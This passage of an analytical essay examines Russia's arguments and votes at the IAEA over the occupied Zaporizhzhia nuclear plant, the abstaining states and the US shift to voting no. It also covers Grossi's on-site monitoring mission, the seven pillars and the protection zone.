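Russia itself has relied on the principle behind the Osirak resolution. In September 2025 Ulyanov told the Board that the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites that June had violated the IAEA's Statute and the UN Charter (Ulyanov, 2025, *Statement by Permanent Representative of the Russia to the International Organizations*). In a second statement on Iran the same day, he regretted that Grossi's report left out what the Secretariat had already published about the destruction (Ulyanov, 2025, *Statement by Permanent Representative of Russia to the International Organizations in Vienna*).

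Moscow could reconcile this with its stance on the ZNPP by saying that the Board may condemn an attack on a nuclear site but may not settle borders, but that would not explain its objection to discussing the power grid. In January 2026 the Board held an extraordinary meeting on Russian strikes against Ukrainian substations. Ulyanov objected that the subject lay outside the Board's purview (Davenport, 2026, *IAEA Board Discusses Nuclear Safety in Ukraine*), though the Board could discuss the strikes without ruling on any border. A week later Grossi reported that attacks on the grid had caused a reactor at a working Ukrainian plant to disconnect and shut down automatically. Ulyanov did not deny the strikes but called them a response to Ukrainian attacks on civilian infrastructure in Russia, a justification that has no bearing on the Board's competence.

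Russia's objection is strongest against the Board's demand for withdrawal and weakest against the resolutions on the grid, which Russia opposed for the same reason.

### Errors in the texts and Ukrainian fire

Russia also disputes the factual claims in the Board's resolutions. After the first resolution, Ulyanov wrote that it contained "intentional politically motivated lies and mistakes" and that Russia had asked three times for concrete facts and received no answer, according to Arab News' *Pakistan abstains from vote as IAEA board 'deplores' Russian invasion of Ukraine* (2022). In November 2022 the Russian mission called the third resolution "unprofessionally drafted" and said it contained factual errors, according to Interfax's *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution calling on Russia to withdraw* (2022).

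By 2024 Ulyanov's favourite example was the standard call on Russia to cease all actions "against and at" nuclear facilities. He told the Conference that he had repeatedly asked the sponsors what this meant and that none of them could say. The phrase is loose. The ZNPP needs staff to run its pumps, and it would become more dangerous if the staff Russia controls there stopped all their "actions" overnight. But the Board had said from the start that the purpose was for Ukraine to regain control, and since November 2022 it has also said plainly that Russian personnel should leave.

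Ulyanov made a mistake of his own in the same speech when he said that Russian forces had "never fired at nuclear facilities". They took the ZNPP by force in March 2022, in fighting that set a training building on fire. He also made the narrower claim that nobody had attacked the plants still under Ukrainian control in the past two and a half years. Ukraine's delegate had just told the Conference about Russian drones over the South Ukraine plant and debris 1.7 kilometres from it, but had not reported a hit on the plant itself.

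Russia's main complaint about the texts is that they leave out Ukrainian attacks. Ulyanov listed shelling of the ZNPP from July to November 2022, drone strikes since April 2024, a fire in one of the two cooling towers, and an attack on Enerhodar that same morning. He added that strangers had sent plant workers death threats that included the workers' names and photographs. He argued that if the Conference mentioned none of this, it would be telling Ukraine that it could carry on with impunity.

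He cited 2,054 Ukrainian drone flights near the plant in four months, about 17 a day. That figure does not by itself show that the reactors were targets, because the plant stands on the front line and drones would fly there anyway. He also said that the agency's staff regularly confirmed the attacks. They have confirmed strikes, including at least three direct hits on 7 April 2024, but Grossi has not said who was responsible, despite Russia's demands that he name Ukraine.

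Moscow overstates its case when it treats Ukraine as the only danger. In *Foreign Ministry Spokeswoman Maria Zakharova's comment on disconnection*, Zakharova (2024) called the "Kiev regime" the "sole threat" to the plant. In March 2026 Ulyanov described Ukrainian "provocations" as the only real threat, according to TASS's *What is known about IAEA's adoption of pro-Ukrainian resolution*. Even if Ukraine launched every drone, it did not lay the mines inside the perimeter fence. Russia also holds the bank of the river where the plant stands, and in April 2024 the agency's team heard several rounds of artillery going out from near the plant, as Britain's deputy representative noted in *Extraordinary IAEA Board of Governors meeting, April 2024* (Murray, 2024).

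Still, the complaint about one-sidedness has some merit. Ukraine's supporters answer that the plant is under fire because Russia occupies it, but they could believe that and still ask both armies to stop shooting. A government that wants the attacks to stop, whoever is behind them, has a reason to hesitate to support a text that makes demands only of Russia.

Ulyanov also accused Ukraine of trying to seize the Kursk nuclear plant in Russia in August 2024 "for nuclear blackmail". Ukrainian troops had entered the Kursk region but did not reach the plant, and he offered the Conference no evidence of the plan. The accusation is also hard to reconcile with Russia's defence, because if capturing another country's nuclear plant is blackmail, the agency has good reason to object to Russia's seizure of the plant at Enerhodar.

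### The claim that the plant is Russian

In March 2025, after press reports that the plant might pass to Ukraine or come under some form of joint control, the Russian Foreign Ministry set out Russia's claim in *Foreign Ministry Statement in connection with media reports* (2025). The ministry argued that the Zaporizhzhia region joined Russia after a referendum in September 2022, and that Putin's decree of 5 October placed the plant under Russian jurisdiction. It said Russia is therefore responsible for the ZNPP, because international law makes each state responsible for nuclear safety on its own territory. The ministry called this a "long-established fact that the international community only needs to recognise". Russia's UN ambassador sent the statement to the Security Council as an official document (Nebenzia (2025), in *Letter dated 26 March 2025*).

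In resolution ES-11/4, the UN General Assembly rejected Russia's claim that the Zaporizhzhia region had become Russian territory. If that claim were sound, the rest of Russia's argument would follow, and every call for the plant's return would be a call on Russia to give up territory. The resolution does not bind Russia as a Security Council decision would, but Russia is bound by the rule behind it, the UN Charter's ban on using force against another state's territorial integrity. The referendum does not make the annexation lawful. Russian officials reported that 93 per cent had voted to join Russia, according to Nuclear Engineering International, but they held the vote under occupation, in a region whose capital Russia did not control.

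In his February 2024 report, Grossi cited General Assembly resolution ES-11/4 and wrote that the agency "complies with this resolution" (IAEA, 2024).

The timing also weakens Russia's case. Its sovereignty argument may explain its later votes, but not its first two, because it voted against the Board's second resolution on 15 September 2022, before it had held the referendum or claimed the region. It had taken the plant in March, so for more than half a year it refused to leave a plant that it did not yet say was Russian.

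The ministry ruled out joint operation with any country as well. It said that there was no precedent anywhere, that it would be unclear who had to ensure safety or pay for an accident, and that NATO's intelligence services worked too closely with Ukraine for Russia to admit member states even temporarily. The claim about precedent is too sweeping, since Slovenia and Croatia each own half of the Krško plant in Slovenia. But Slovenia alone regulates Krško, and the two countries are not at war. Moscow and Kyiv both want a single operator answering to a single regulator, but each wants them to be its own.

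### What Russia does with its seat

Russia cannot block a resolution in Vienna, so it tries to make each one look contested. It asked for the vote at the 2024 Conference, and in March 2026 it urged the Board to reject the Canadian and Dutch draft and asked for a vote on that too. Without these requests, the Conference and the Board could have adopted the texts by a consensus that appeared to include Russia. A vote lets hesitant governments abstain, and Ulyanov then counts the abstentions on Russia's side.

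After the 2024 vote, he said the resolution's supporters barely outnumbered the states that withheld support, though the count was 65 to 51. He called this a strong signal to Ukraine to stop attacking nuclear facilities. But South Africa and Brazil had just said they abstained because they thought parts of the text went beyond the agency's mandate.

In September 2022 the Russian mission said that "the majority of humanity" had refused to support the Board's text, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA board calls for Russia to hand over control of Zaporizhzhia*. The nine countries that voted no or abstained, including China and India, had a combined population of about 3.5 billion. That was far more than the population of the 26 countries that voted yes, but less than half of humanity, and most of the world's governments had no vote.

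Ulyanov also disputes procedure. When the American ambassador, Laura Holgate, began to speak after the 2024 vote, he objected that the rules forbid a sponsor from explaining its vote on its own proposal. The President of the Conference replied that she was making a general statement, which custom allows. Ulyanov intervened four times and accused the President of a "flagrant violation" of the rules. Holgate invited him to challenge the ruling formally if he disagreed. He did not challenge it, and she finished her speech.

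Russia's attitude to extraordinary meetings depends on who requests them. The day before the January 2026 meeting, which the Netherlands had requested, Ulyanov wrote that it "isn't quite clear what is the reason for the urgency", according to Interfax's *IAEA Board of Governors to hold extraordinary meeting on Ukraine on Fri* (2026). At the meeting, he accused Board members of using it to pressure Russia.

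Yet in April 2024, after drones hit the ZNPP, Russia itself had requested an extraordinary meeting (Denisova, 2024, *UN nuclear watchdog's board to meet on Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant attacks*). Ukraine also requested one, and the chairman convened the Board for 11 April on the basis of both letters, Russia's first (UNN, *The IAEA will hold a meeting on the situation at ZNPP*). The Board adopted no resolution, but by asking for the meeting, Russia had accepted that armed attacks on a nuclear plant are the Board's business, regardless of what Ulyanov said about the grid in 2026.

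Murray opened the British statement at the April meeting by objecting to "inaccuracies" in GOV/2024/19, a paper listed on the provisional agenda that was probably Russia's letter of request. She said Britain "does not recognise the facility as described in that document" and cited ES-11/4, four Board resolutions and one General Conference resolution to support the position that the plant is Ukrainian. Board papers stay in the agency's records, and Britain did not want the Russian description to stand there unchallenged.

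Russia regularly sends the Secretariat notes on the state of the plant and asks it to circulate them to all member states. One went out on 7 March 2024, the day the Board called for the plant's return. In that note, the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Russian Federation to the Agency* (2024), Russia refers to "the Russian nuclear facility" and says that its forces had "suppressed" 278 Ukrainian aerial vehicles in a week.

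The rest of the note is routine plant data: the condition of each reactor, the water level in the cooling pond to the centimetre and the number of employees who have had a medical check-up. It says that the plant has diesel fuel for more than 22 days and that Rostekhnadzor has carried out four inspections. Much of this is useful to anyone worried about an accident, but it also presents Russia as an ordinary operator of an ordinary plant. The Secretariat circulates the notes as communications from a member state and does not endorse them. Russia also had one circulated in the Security Council in November 2024 (Polyanskiy (2024), in *Letter dated 15 November 2024*).

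### Rejecting the Board and thanking the Director General

Russia treats Grossi very differently from how it treats the Board that appointed him. On 6 March 2024 he met Putin for talks that he called "professional and frank", according to the IAEA's *Update 215* (2024). The next day, the Board voted for the plant's return. On 13 March, the Foreign Ministry in Moscow expressed "special gratitude" to Grossi. In the same statement, it said that it would regard any resolution calling for the plant's return, or any move to put the plant under international control, as an attempt to infringe Russia's sovereignty. TASS's *Russia to continue to protect Zaporozhye NPP from Kiev, its Western curators* reported the ministry as saying that Grossi had visited Russia twelve times since March 2022, "including four visits to the ZNPP".

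Moscow has given different accounts of why the agency's experts are there. In the March statement, it said that Russia had invited them and that their first task was to prevent threats from Ukraine. Less than a month later, after the drone strikes of 7 April, it said that Grossi had asked to send them and Russia had agreed. The "only rationale", according to Russia's *Foreign Ministry Statement in connection with Ukraine's attacks on Zaporozhye NPP* (2024), was the hope that their presence would stop Ukrainian attacks or that the agency would at least name Ukraine as the attacker. Russia let the mission stay even though it had failed by that standard.

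Russia evidently also gets help with power line repairs from the arrangement. In autumn 2025 Alexey Likhachev, the head of Rosatom, thanked Grossi for helping to arrange a local ceasefire that allowed crews to repair two lines, according to Rosatom's *Russia and IAEA hold consultations on Zaporozhskaya NPP*. Likhachev again credited Grossi personally with the ceasefires in 2026. Russia needs those lines to keep the plant cooled, but it cannot arrange repairs on the front without Ukraine's agreement, which Grossi can seek.

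The same officials carry out both halves of the policy. When Grossi came to Kaliningrad for consultations in June 2025, Likhachev led a Russian delegation that included Ulyanov and the head of Rostekhnadzor, according to Rosatom's *Another round of Interdepartmental consultations with the IAEA takes place in Kaliningrad* (2025).

By September 2026 Moscow had hardened its language about the resolutions. Kryukov reported that the Foreign Ministry accused a "narrow group" of Western countries of using the agency for political ends, contrary to its purely technical mandate. The ministry called the new General Conference resolution, like earlier ones, "legally and politically void" for Russia and said Russia would carry out none of its provisions. According to RT's *МИД: Россия продолжит обеспечивать безопасность Запорожской АЭС* (2026), the ministry said Russia would continue to ensure the plant's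 safety under its own law and its international obligations.

Russia calls the Conference's resolution void, but the resolution is a recommendation, so Russia could decline it without denying that the Conference had the power to make it. Russia also does not reject everything in the texts it calls void. In 2024 the Conference backed both the agency's continued presence at the ZNPP and the plant's return to Ukraine, and Russia has kept hosting the experts while refusing to hand over the plant.

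## The states that would not condemn Russia

The governments that explained their abstentions in Vienna gave Ulyanov little reason to count them on Russia's side, as he does. None of these governments called the ZNPP Russian, and South Africa said outright that Ukraine's regulator should control it. Their main objection was that the agency was the wrong body to demand Ukrainian control.

### Who abstained

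Board meetings are closed, so reporters learned how each state voted mostly from diplomats. India, Pakistan, South Africa and Vietnam abstained on all three resolutions of 2022, according to Deccan Herald (2022), BusinessLIVE's *SA abstains in IAEA vote on resolution* (2022) and Cyprus Mail. Interfax identified the two states that missed the November vote. Murphy named four of the ten states that abstained in March 2026.

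| Vote | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2022 | India, Pakistan, Senegal, South Africa, Vietnam | Burundi, Mexico |
| 15 September 2022 | Burundi, Egypt, India, Pakistan, Senegal, South Africa, Vietnam | None |
| 17 November 2022 | India, Kenya, Namibia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Vietnam | Burundi, Libya |
| 5 March 2026 | Brazil, Egypt, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and six others | One state |

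The total in favour was 26 in both March and September 2022, but the states voting yes were not all the same. Egypt must have voted yes in March, because diplomats named every state that did not and Egypt was not among them. It abstained in September, when Mexico, which had missed the March vote, voted yes.

Egypt may have had a commercial reason, though this is only a guess. Rosatom is building Egypt's first nuclear power plant, at El Dabaa, and poured the first concrete there in July 2022. The Board's September resolution was the first to object to Rosatom's presence at the ZNPP. India, another Rosatom customer, had abstained from the start.

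Brazil changed its position later. By the same process of elimination, it must have voted in November 2022 for the demand that Russia leave the plant, but it abstained on a similar demand in the General Conference in September 2023. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who hoped to mediate in the war, became president between the two votes. His arrival may explain the change better than any difference between the two texts.

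### The agency as the wrong forum

The Conference voted on these resolutions by show of hands, and its official records give only totals, so a government's position goes on record only if its delegate speaks. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and Senegal did not explain their votes in 2023 or 2024.

According to the IAEA's record of the 2023 debate, Pakistan's delegate said that a technical body with a clearly defined mandate should avoid wider security questions, because taking them up could compromise its impartiality and its ability to do its job. Thailand and Brazil also said that parts of the text belonged in other forums. All three countries praised the agency's work in Ukraine and urged every party to observe the seven pillars.

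States closer to Moscow defended Russia. In the 2024 debate, according to the IAEA's record, Syria said it had voted no because Russia was a responsible state that understood nuclear safety, and Nicaragua thanked Russia for its efforts to protect the plant.

Of these states, South Africa explained its position most often. On 3 March 2022 its ambassador, Rapulane Molekane, told the Board that his country would prefer the UN to deal with the war, ideally in the Security Council, though he conceded that the Council "in its unreformed archaic state is unable to act" (*Explanation of Vote Delivered by Ambassador Rapulane Molekane*, 2022). In the same speech, given before Russian troops attacked the ZNPP that night, he warned that attacks on nuclear facilities would lead the Board to take "harsh action against the perpetrators".

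Six days later, South Africa's ambassador asked for Ukraine's nuclear regulator, SNRIU, to have "complete command and control" of all the country's nuclear facilities (*Statement Delivered by Ambassador Rapulane Molekane*, 2022). The Board did not tie the plant's return to SNRIU's licence until two years later. Yet South Africa abstained when the Conference considered the same demand in September 2023. It objected specifically to paragraph 2, which called for unauthorised personnel to leave and for the plant to be returned to Ukraine.

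A government can consistently believe that Ukraine should run the plant and that it is not the agency's role to tell troops to leave it. But this would leave the demand to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Brazil avoided part of the problem by also naming the UN General Assembly, where Russia has no veto. The Assembly did demand the plant's return in July 2024, but 60 states abstained there too, even though troop withdrawals and sovereignty are within its remit. At least some governments must therefore have had objections other than the forum.

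The sponsors denied that they were politicising the agency. At the 2023 Conference, Ukraine's delegate said anything affecting nuclear safety was the agency's business, and cited reports of Russian military trucks inside the turbine halls and combat positions on the reactor roofs. A year later the European Union argued that the subject did not belong only at the UN in New York, because none of the risks Grossi reported had existed before the invasion. Britain told the IAEA Board in December 2024 that its resolution on the power grid was "not about politics but the prevention of a nuclear incident".

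The military trucks in the turbine hall are good evidence against Pakistan's argument, since they are a fire hazard whatever anyone thinks about the war. They are weaker evidence against South Africa's argument, because the agency could ask for their removal without deciding who should run the plant.

### Consensus and room for talks

Molekane also complained in March 2022 about how the sponsors had prepared the first resolution. He said every Board member should have an equal chance to amend a text before a vote. Poland and Canada had asked for the meeting only five days earlier.

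The sponsors took more time over the 2023 Conference resolution. Costa Rica, speaking also for Canada, Finland and Singapore, said they had circulated two earlier drafts and held an open consultation ten days before the vote, and that no delegation had sent in a written proposal. South Africa thanked the drafters for trying to win as much support as possible, and this time objected only on grounds of mandate. China still complained that the sponsors had not consulted properly. Ulyanov said that several countries had suggested calling on both Russia and Ukraine to show restraint, but that Canada and Finland had prevented it. His account and Costa Rica's could both be true if the countries made their suggestions orally.

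Many abstainers also wanted to leave room for diplomacy. On 9 March 2022 Molekane cited South Africa's history of conflict as proof that "it is never too late to talk". In April 2024 Molekane again called for a negotiated settlement and asked the Board not to expect inspectors to do the work of military investigators. Zimbabwe told the 2023 Conference that the solution was dialogue, not more weapons. None of these statements showed that a resolution had hindered talks. Russia has kept dealing with Grossi after every vote, which suggests that it can tolerate the Board's condemnation.

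South Africa raised another objection when it abstained on a resolution about Iran. On the day of the third Ukraine resolution, the Board also voted on Iran's failure to answer the agency's questions about three sites. Molekane explained South Africa's abstention in a statement of 17 November 2022, saying that having frequent resolutions on the same subject "diminishes their value and impact". The United States later made much the same argument about Ukraine.

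The sponsors reply that silence would reward Russia, which already has the plant and would gain if other governments stopped objecting. Poland told the 2023 Conference that no permanent member of the Security Council had occupied another state's peaceful nuclear installation before, and that the international community would not accept seizure as a way of claiming ownership. In March 2026 Britain told the IAEA Board that it had to strengthen its resolve because Russia had not acted on its earlier calls.

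This is a fair argument against dropping the subject, but states that abstained could still raise it. Pakistan, Thailand and Brazil all warned about the danger at the plant when they explained their abstentions. Mexico would have preferred a more technical text in 2023, but it voted yes to support Grossi's work.

### How the United States came to vote no

Until 2025 the United States was among Ukraine's strongest supporters in Vienna. In 2023 it called on Russia to withdraw all its military and civilian personnel from the ZNPP, and said it was "proud to have voted" for the resolution. In 2024 it co-sponsored the next one and told the Conference that the plant "unequivocally belonged to Ukraine".

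After Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, the United States began to withdraw its support in stages. In June, 48 delegations made a joint statement to the Board about the plant and the agency's access to it. Energoatom's *Joint statement on nuclear safety, security and safeguards in Ukraine* lists them, and the United States is not among them. In September, according to Ulyanov, the United States and Hungary abstained in the General Conference. A year earlier, Hungary's delegate, speaking for the European Union, had urged everyone to vote for the resolution. Ulyanov welcomed a record number of abstentions and wrote that "common sense is paving the way", according to TASS's *Number of abstentions on IAEA's anti-Russian resolution speaks to common sense* (2025).

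In January 2026 the Netherlands and 11 other countries asked for the extraordinary Board meeting on Russian strikes against Ukraine's grid. The 12 included every G7 member except the United States, according to the list in Insurance Journal's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Discusses Risks to Ukraine's Nuclear Safety After Russian Strikes* (2026). At the meeting, however, the American chargé d'affaires, Howard Solomon, called for all strikes on Ukraine's energy infrastructure to stop. He described the situation as "unacceptable and extremely dangerous", Davenport reported.

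On 24 February the United States abstained on a UN General Assembly resolution that backed Ukraine's international borders, saying that some of the language could distract from peace negotiations. On 5 March it joined Russia, China and Niger in voting against the Board's resolution on the grid. Solomon told the Board that the United States still supported the agency's work in Ukraine, but not "an unnecessary resolution that does not help achieve peace between Ukraine and Russia".

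American negotiators may have avoided the General Assembly's text because it affirmed Ukraine's borders, and Trump had been pressing Ukraine for a quick deal that could involve giving up land. The Board's resolution was about the power supply to nuclear plants, on which the United States agreed with the sponsors. The United States told the Board that grid instability, damaged infrastructure and disconnected power lines "all directly threaten nuclear safety". The Board said nearly the same about the attacks that caused the damage, while the American statement was addressed to "parties" in general.

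Tommy Pigott, a State Department spokesman, gave a further reason after the vote. According to Censor.NET's *United States continues to support IAEA's work in Ukraine* (2026), he said that critics were deliberately distorting "procedural actions" by the United States that were meant to end "repetitive and unnecessary resolutions". This helps to explain why the United States voted no instead of abstaining again, since a no vote signals more clearly that it wants the resolutions to stop.

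Much of the March text was repetitive because it restated the Board's December 2024 finding. But the Board also asked Grossi to propose "additional measures to prevent a nuclear accident" if the risks grew, AFP reported. The United States did not apply the same standard to Iran. In November 2025 it had joined France, Germany and Britain in sponsoring yet another Board resolution on Iran's safeguards obligations, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Russia, China and Niger voted against that resolution too, so Niger's vote in March may be weak evidence of its view of Ukraine's power grid.

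Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, replied that hitting substations that feed nuclear sites was "not 'just' another strike" but a deliberate attempt to create a blackout, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Unnecessary resolution* (2026).

### How much the majority needs its largest members

The sponsors did not need the American vote to pass the resolution. A tie would have required eight of their 20 supporters to vote no instead.

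Few other governments seem to have followed Washington. When the United States and Hungary abstained in the Conference in 2025, votes in favour fell by only three. The larger shift came between 2023 and 2024, when the United States still firmly supported Ukraine. Votes in favour fell from 69 to 65 and abstentions rose from 33 to 43. In March 2026 Argentina voted yes, although its president, Javier Milei, is one of Trump's closest allies.

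South Africa also voted yes, although it had abstained on all three of the Board's 2022 resolutions and on the Conference's texts of 2023 and 2024. Its general view of the war had not obviously changed. In its *South African Statement* at the General Assembly in February 2026, the government still regretted "a war that could have been resolved diplomatically".

The subject of the resolution is a more likely explanation. The Board was dealing with the power supply to nuclear plants, whereas in 2023 South Africa had objected to the paragraph on withdrawing personnel and returning the ZNPP. If the subject was the reason, South Africa's earlier complaint about the mandate was sincere, and the sponsors can win over some abstainers by keeping to technical matters. Fifty-seven delegations joined a statement on the grid in November 2025, nine more than had joined the June statement on the plant (Australian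 Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *IAEA Extraordinary Board of Governors Meeting*, 2026).

Brazil gave the same reason as South Africa for abstaining in 2023 and 2024. It abstained again in March 2026, although that text had a narrower subject and the reason hardly applied to it.

The Board cannot force Russia to do anything, so its resolutions depend on governments willing to press Moscow themselves. The United States has more means of doing that than any other member, so South Africa's vote could replace the American one in the count but not American influence. The United States was negotiating with Russia over the war when it voted no.

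## The Director General's case for staying at the plant

Some governments that declined to vote for resolutions on Ukraine, among them Brazil and, in 2026, the United States, still backed the agency's work there. Grossi's mission at the ZNPP thus has wider support than any resolution about the plant. His case for keeping it there starts from the agency's limited powers. It cannot remove an army, but it can put engineers inside the plant, publish what they see and ask both sides for small practical concessions, such as a pause in the fighting while a crew repairs a power line. This work requires Russia to let the engineers in and Ukraine to let them cross its side of the front.

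### An interim measure

Grossi has presented the mission as an interim measure, not an alternative to peace. In the *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* of 2 March 2022, he said that the best thing for the safety of Ukraine's nuclear sites would be for the conflict "to end now". According to the IAEA, he repeated the point to the UN Security Council that October and added that a permanent team and a protection zone around the plant were critical in the meantime.

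The argument for staying depends on timing, because the fuel needs cooling every day and Russia has not complied with the Board's demand for withdrawal since 2022. That demand may be right in law, but it does nothing to help restore a cut power line until Russia complies. A government can believe that only Ukraine has the right to run the plant and still want someone neutral to check the diesel tanks now.

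Grossi also needed people at the plant to do the monitoring and reporting the Board had asked for. According to the IAEA, it was receiving conflicting accounts of the plant's condition and damage before his team arrived. Ukraine's regulator, on which he had relied in the first days of the war, could no longer inspect the site. If he had stayed away, he would have had to choose between Russian and Ukrainian claims or report both without judging them. The Board majority has to accept some dealings with Russia if it wants reliable reports from the plant while Russia occupies it.

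The Director General still described the occupation despite those dealings. In November 2022 he reported that plant staff were under pressure to sign contracts with Rosatom while Energoatom urged them not to, and that Russian forces had detained the plant's director, Ihor Murashov, and two other managers. In May 2023 the IAEA told the Board that a Moscow-based company was gradually taking over operations, and that Russia had announced this would be complete by 1 January 2028. Russia let the team stay after both reports.

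The weakest point in Grossi's case is that the mission needs permission from both Russia and Ukraine. Either government could end it by refusing passage to the next team, which gives him a lasting reason to avoid offending them. He has declined to say who attacks the plant. A measure he described in 2022 as temporary has also lasted more than four years.

### The seven pillars

At the Board's emergency meeting on 2 March 2022, two days before Russian troops took the ZNPP, Grossi set out seven requirements for nuclear safety in wartime, which the agency calls the seven pillars. He derived them from three things that engineers have to do at any reactor: contain the radioactive material, control the chain reaction and cool the fuel.

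| Pillar | Related IAEA publications | What the agency recommended for the ZNPP in September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reactors, fuel pools and waste stores remain physically intact | Plant design (SSR-2/1), containment (SSG-53), storage of spent fuel (SSG-15) and waste (WS-G-6.1) | Stop shelling on and near the site, and agree on a protection zone |
| 2. Safety and security equipment works at all times | Plant operation (SSR-2/2), physical protection (NSS-13) | Run the physical protection system as licensed, and remove vehicles that could get in the way of equipment |
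| 3. Staff can do their work and make decisions free of undue pressure | Leadership and management (GSR Part 2), conduct of operations (NS-G-2.14) | Restore proper working conditions, support for families and clear lines of authority |
| 4. The grid provides secure off-site power | Plant design (SSR-2/1) | Restore all the back-up lines in the plant's design |
| 5. Supplies and transport reach the site without interruption | Leadership and management (GSR Part 2) | Keep supply chains working, with safe transport corridors |
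| 6. Radiation monitoring and emergency arrangements work on and off the site | Environmental monitoring (RS-G-1.8), emergency preparedness (GSR Part 7) | Hold drills and bring the emergency centres back into use |
| 7. The plant can communicate reliably with its regulator and others | Legal and regulatory framework (GSR Part 1) | Provide back-up channels, including internet or satellite links |

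The agency's September 2022 summary report names 19 publications as the main sources of the pillars, 15 on safety and four on security. The IAEA lists them together, so the table matches them to individual pillars by subject. The recommendations come from the report the IAEA sent to the Board that same month.

The agency has always maintained that the pillars add no new requirements to its standards. This made them easy to accept, because member states had already approved the standards by consensus and Grossi could ask Russia and Ukraine to respect the pillars without asking either to agree to a new rule. But the pillars also have no more legal force than the standards, which are advisory.

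The seven pillars are also not entirely neutral, because they assume an operator that controls its own site and answers to one regulator. In November 2022 the agency reported confusion about who was in charge at the plant. The plant cannot meet the third and seventh pillars while two operators and two regulators claim it, even if its equipment works well. Grossi never listed occupation as a violation, but the plant could hardly satisfy all seven pillars while occupied.

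The IAEA says that by February 2024 it was preparing a technical document on how to apply its standards during armed conflict, based on what it had learned in Ukraine.

### Reaching Enerhodar

SNRIU wrote to Grossi on 1 March 2022 to ask for immediate help in keeping Chornobyl and other nuclear sites safe. Three days later, hours after Russian troops took the ZNPP, IAEA (2022) announced that Grossi was ready to travel to Chornobyl to get both sides to commit to the safety of all Ukraine's plants. But he first led missions to sites that Ukraine controlled, visiting the South Ukraine plant at the end of March and Chornobyl in late April, after the Russians had left it.

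Arranging a visit to the ZNPP took much longer. Energoatom objected in June that Ukraine had not invited the Director General there and that a visit would help to legitimise the occupation. Ukraine and Russia also disagreed about the route. Ukraine wanted the team to come through territory it held, which meant crossing the front line. A Russian Foreign Ministry official said in August that this was too dangerous, and Moscow wanted the inspectors to travel through Russia. Safety was a fair concern, but the route also mattered politically, because a team that entered from the Russian side would have treated Moscow as the authority that admits visitors to the plant. On 19 August, after Putin spoke by telephone with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, the French presidency said Putin had dropped the demand.

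By then, shelling had made the visit more urgent. On 5 and 6 August it damaged the plant's power supply, its spent fuel facility and cables in its radiation control system. Grossi told the Security Council on 11 August that all seven pillars had been compromised. In September he thanked the Board for supporting a mission that had taken "painstaking efforts over the past six months", according to the IAEA.

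Grossi arrived in Ukraine on 29 August, met President Volodymyr Zelensky and crossed the front line with his team on 1 September. The inspectors found damage to several buildings, including to the roof of the one that houses fresh nuclear fuel and solid radioactive waste. Grossi left some of his staff at the plant when he returned. On 3 September, nearby shelling forced them to move to the ground floor of the administrative building.

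A single inspection would have shown the plant's condition on only one day. By leaving staff there, Grossi gained a source of information that did not depend on either army. He also hoped their presence would have a "stabilizing influence", which is harder to achieve because it requires soldiers to hold their fire to avoid hitting a few foreign engineers.

The agency and Ukraine's Foreign Ministry agreed on a formal framework for the mission in the autumn. The experts monitor safety and security, talk to the plant's technical staff, identify what the plant needs and give advice. They do not replace the Ukrainian operator or regulator, or change the responsibilities of either. ISAMZ therefore formally assists Ukraine at a Ukrainian plant, but its members have to deal every day with managers who answer to Moscow.

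Between 16 and 23 January 2023 the agency also stationed teams at Chornobyl and at the Rivne, Khmelnytskyy and South Ukraine plants. These teams do not need Russia's permission to enter the sites. Three of them monitor working reactors, where a blackout would be more urgent than at the ZNPP.

### The mission's routine

ISAMZ is small. By late May 2023 only 23 people had served in its first eight teams, about three per team. Grossi then announced that he would enlarge it to take on more monitoring, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA aims to expand team at Zaporizhzhia*. By September 2024 a team had up to five members, with expertise in safety, security and safeguards. Each team stayed for about five weeks, up from three or four in 2022.

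Rotating the team is the most dangerous part of the work. Staff train with the UN's security department beforehand, and a rotation usually involves four to eight days of travel to and from the site. Both sides have to guarantee safe passage at the front line. In February 2023 the relief team waited almost a month for permission to travel while the experts at the plant stayed on. Kitsell noted in a British statement to the Board that a mission vehicle came under attack on its way to the plant in December 2024.

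At the plant, the experts meet the management, question technical staff and do walkdowns, in which they walk through an area and check its equipment. In the first two years they made more than 75 walkdowns of the reactor buildings, more than 75 of the turbine buildings and more than 125 of the main control rooms. They also visited switchyards, pumping stations, diesel generators and the dry store for spent fuel. If each visit to a reactor building covered one unit, the team saw each of the six units about once every two months. The plant's managers have refused the team access to some areas.

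The experts also measure radiation. The occupation interrupted the automatic transfer of data from monitoring stations within 30 kilometres of the plant, so Ukrainian officials could no longer pass the readings to the agency's international database. The mission's staff now send the readings separately and add their own measurements, which other governments can consult.

The team reports every day to the agency's Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna. Grossi uses its findings in his public updates, which numbered more than 160 by May 2023, and in the longer reports he submits before the Board's regular meetings. The report of 31 May 2023, for example, covered 21 February to 30 May and assessed each nuclear site against the seven pillars. It contained only information that the agency had verified. The Board released it to the public on 8 June. Grossi recommended only that the Board "take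 note" of it, which left the members to decide what to do about Russia.

### The protection zone

Five days after reaching the plant, Grossi proposed a "nuclear safety and security protection zone" around it. He presented it as an interim measure until the war ended and stable conditions returned, according to Interfax's *IAEA recommends secure zone be set up around Zaporizhzhya NPP* (2022). NEI Magazine reported that the zone would have covered only the plant and its perimeter.

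For the plan to work, all shelling at, from or near the plant had to stop, and the plant had to recover its back-up power lines. The experts on site would have reported to Grossi on whether the parties kept their commitments.

Grossi discussed the idea with the Ukrainian and Russian foreign ministers, Dmytro Kuleba and Sergei Lavrov, in New York in September 2022. He met Zelensky in Kyiv on 6 October and Putin in St Petersburg on 11 October, and technical talks with both governments followed. In his November report, he cited progress but said, without blaming either side, that an agreement needed more effort and commitment from everyone involved.

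Russia's UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, later blamed the failure on Kyiv, saying it had been unable to negotiate and unwilling to promise not to shell the plant. Ukraine denied that it would ever do anything there that could cause a nuclear incident, and it wanted Russian troops to leave. These demands were hard to reconcile because Russia wanted the agreement to protect the position that Ukraine was asking it to give up.

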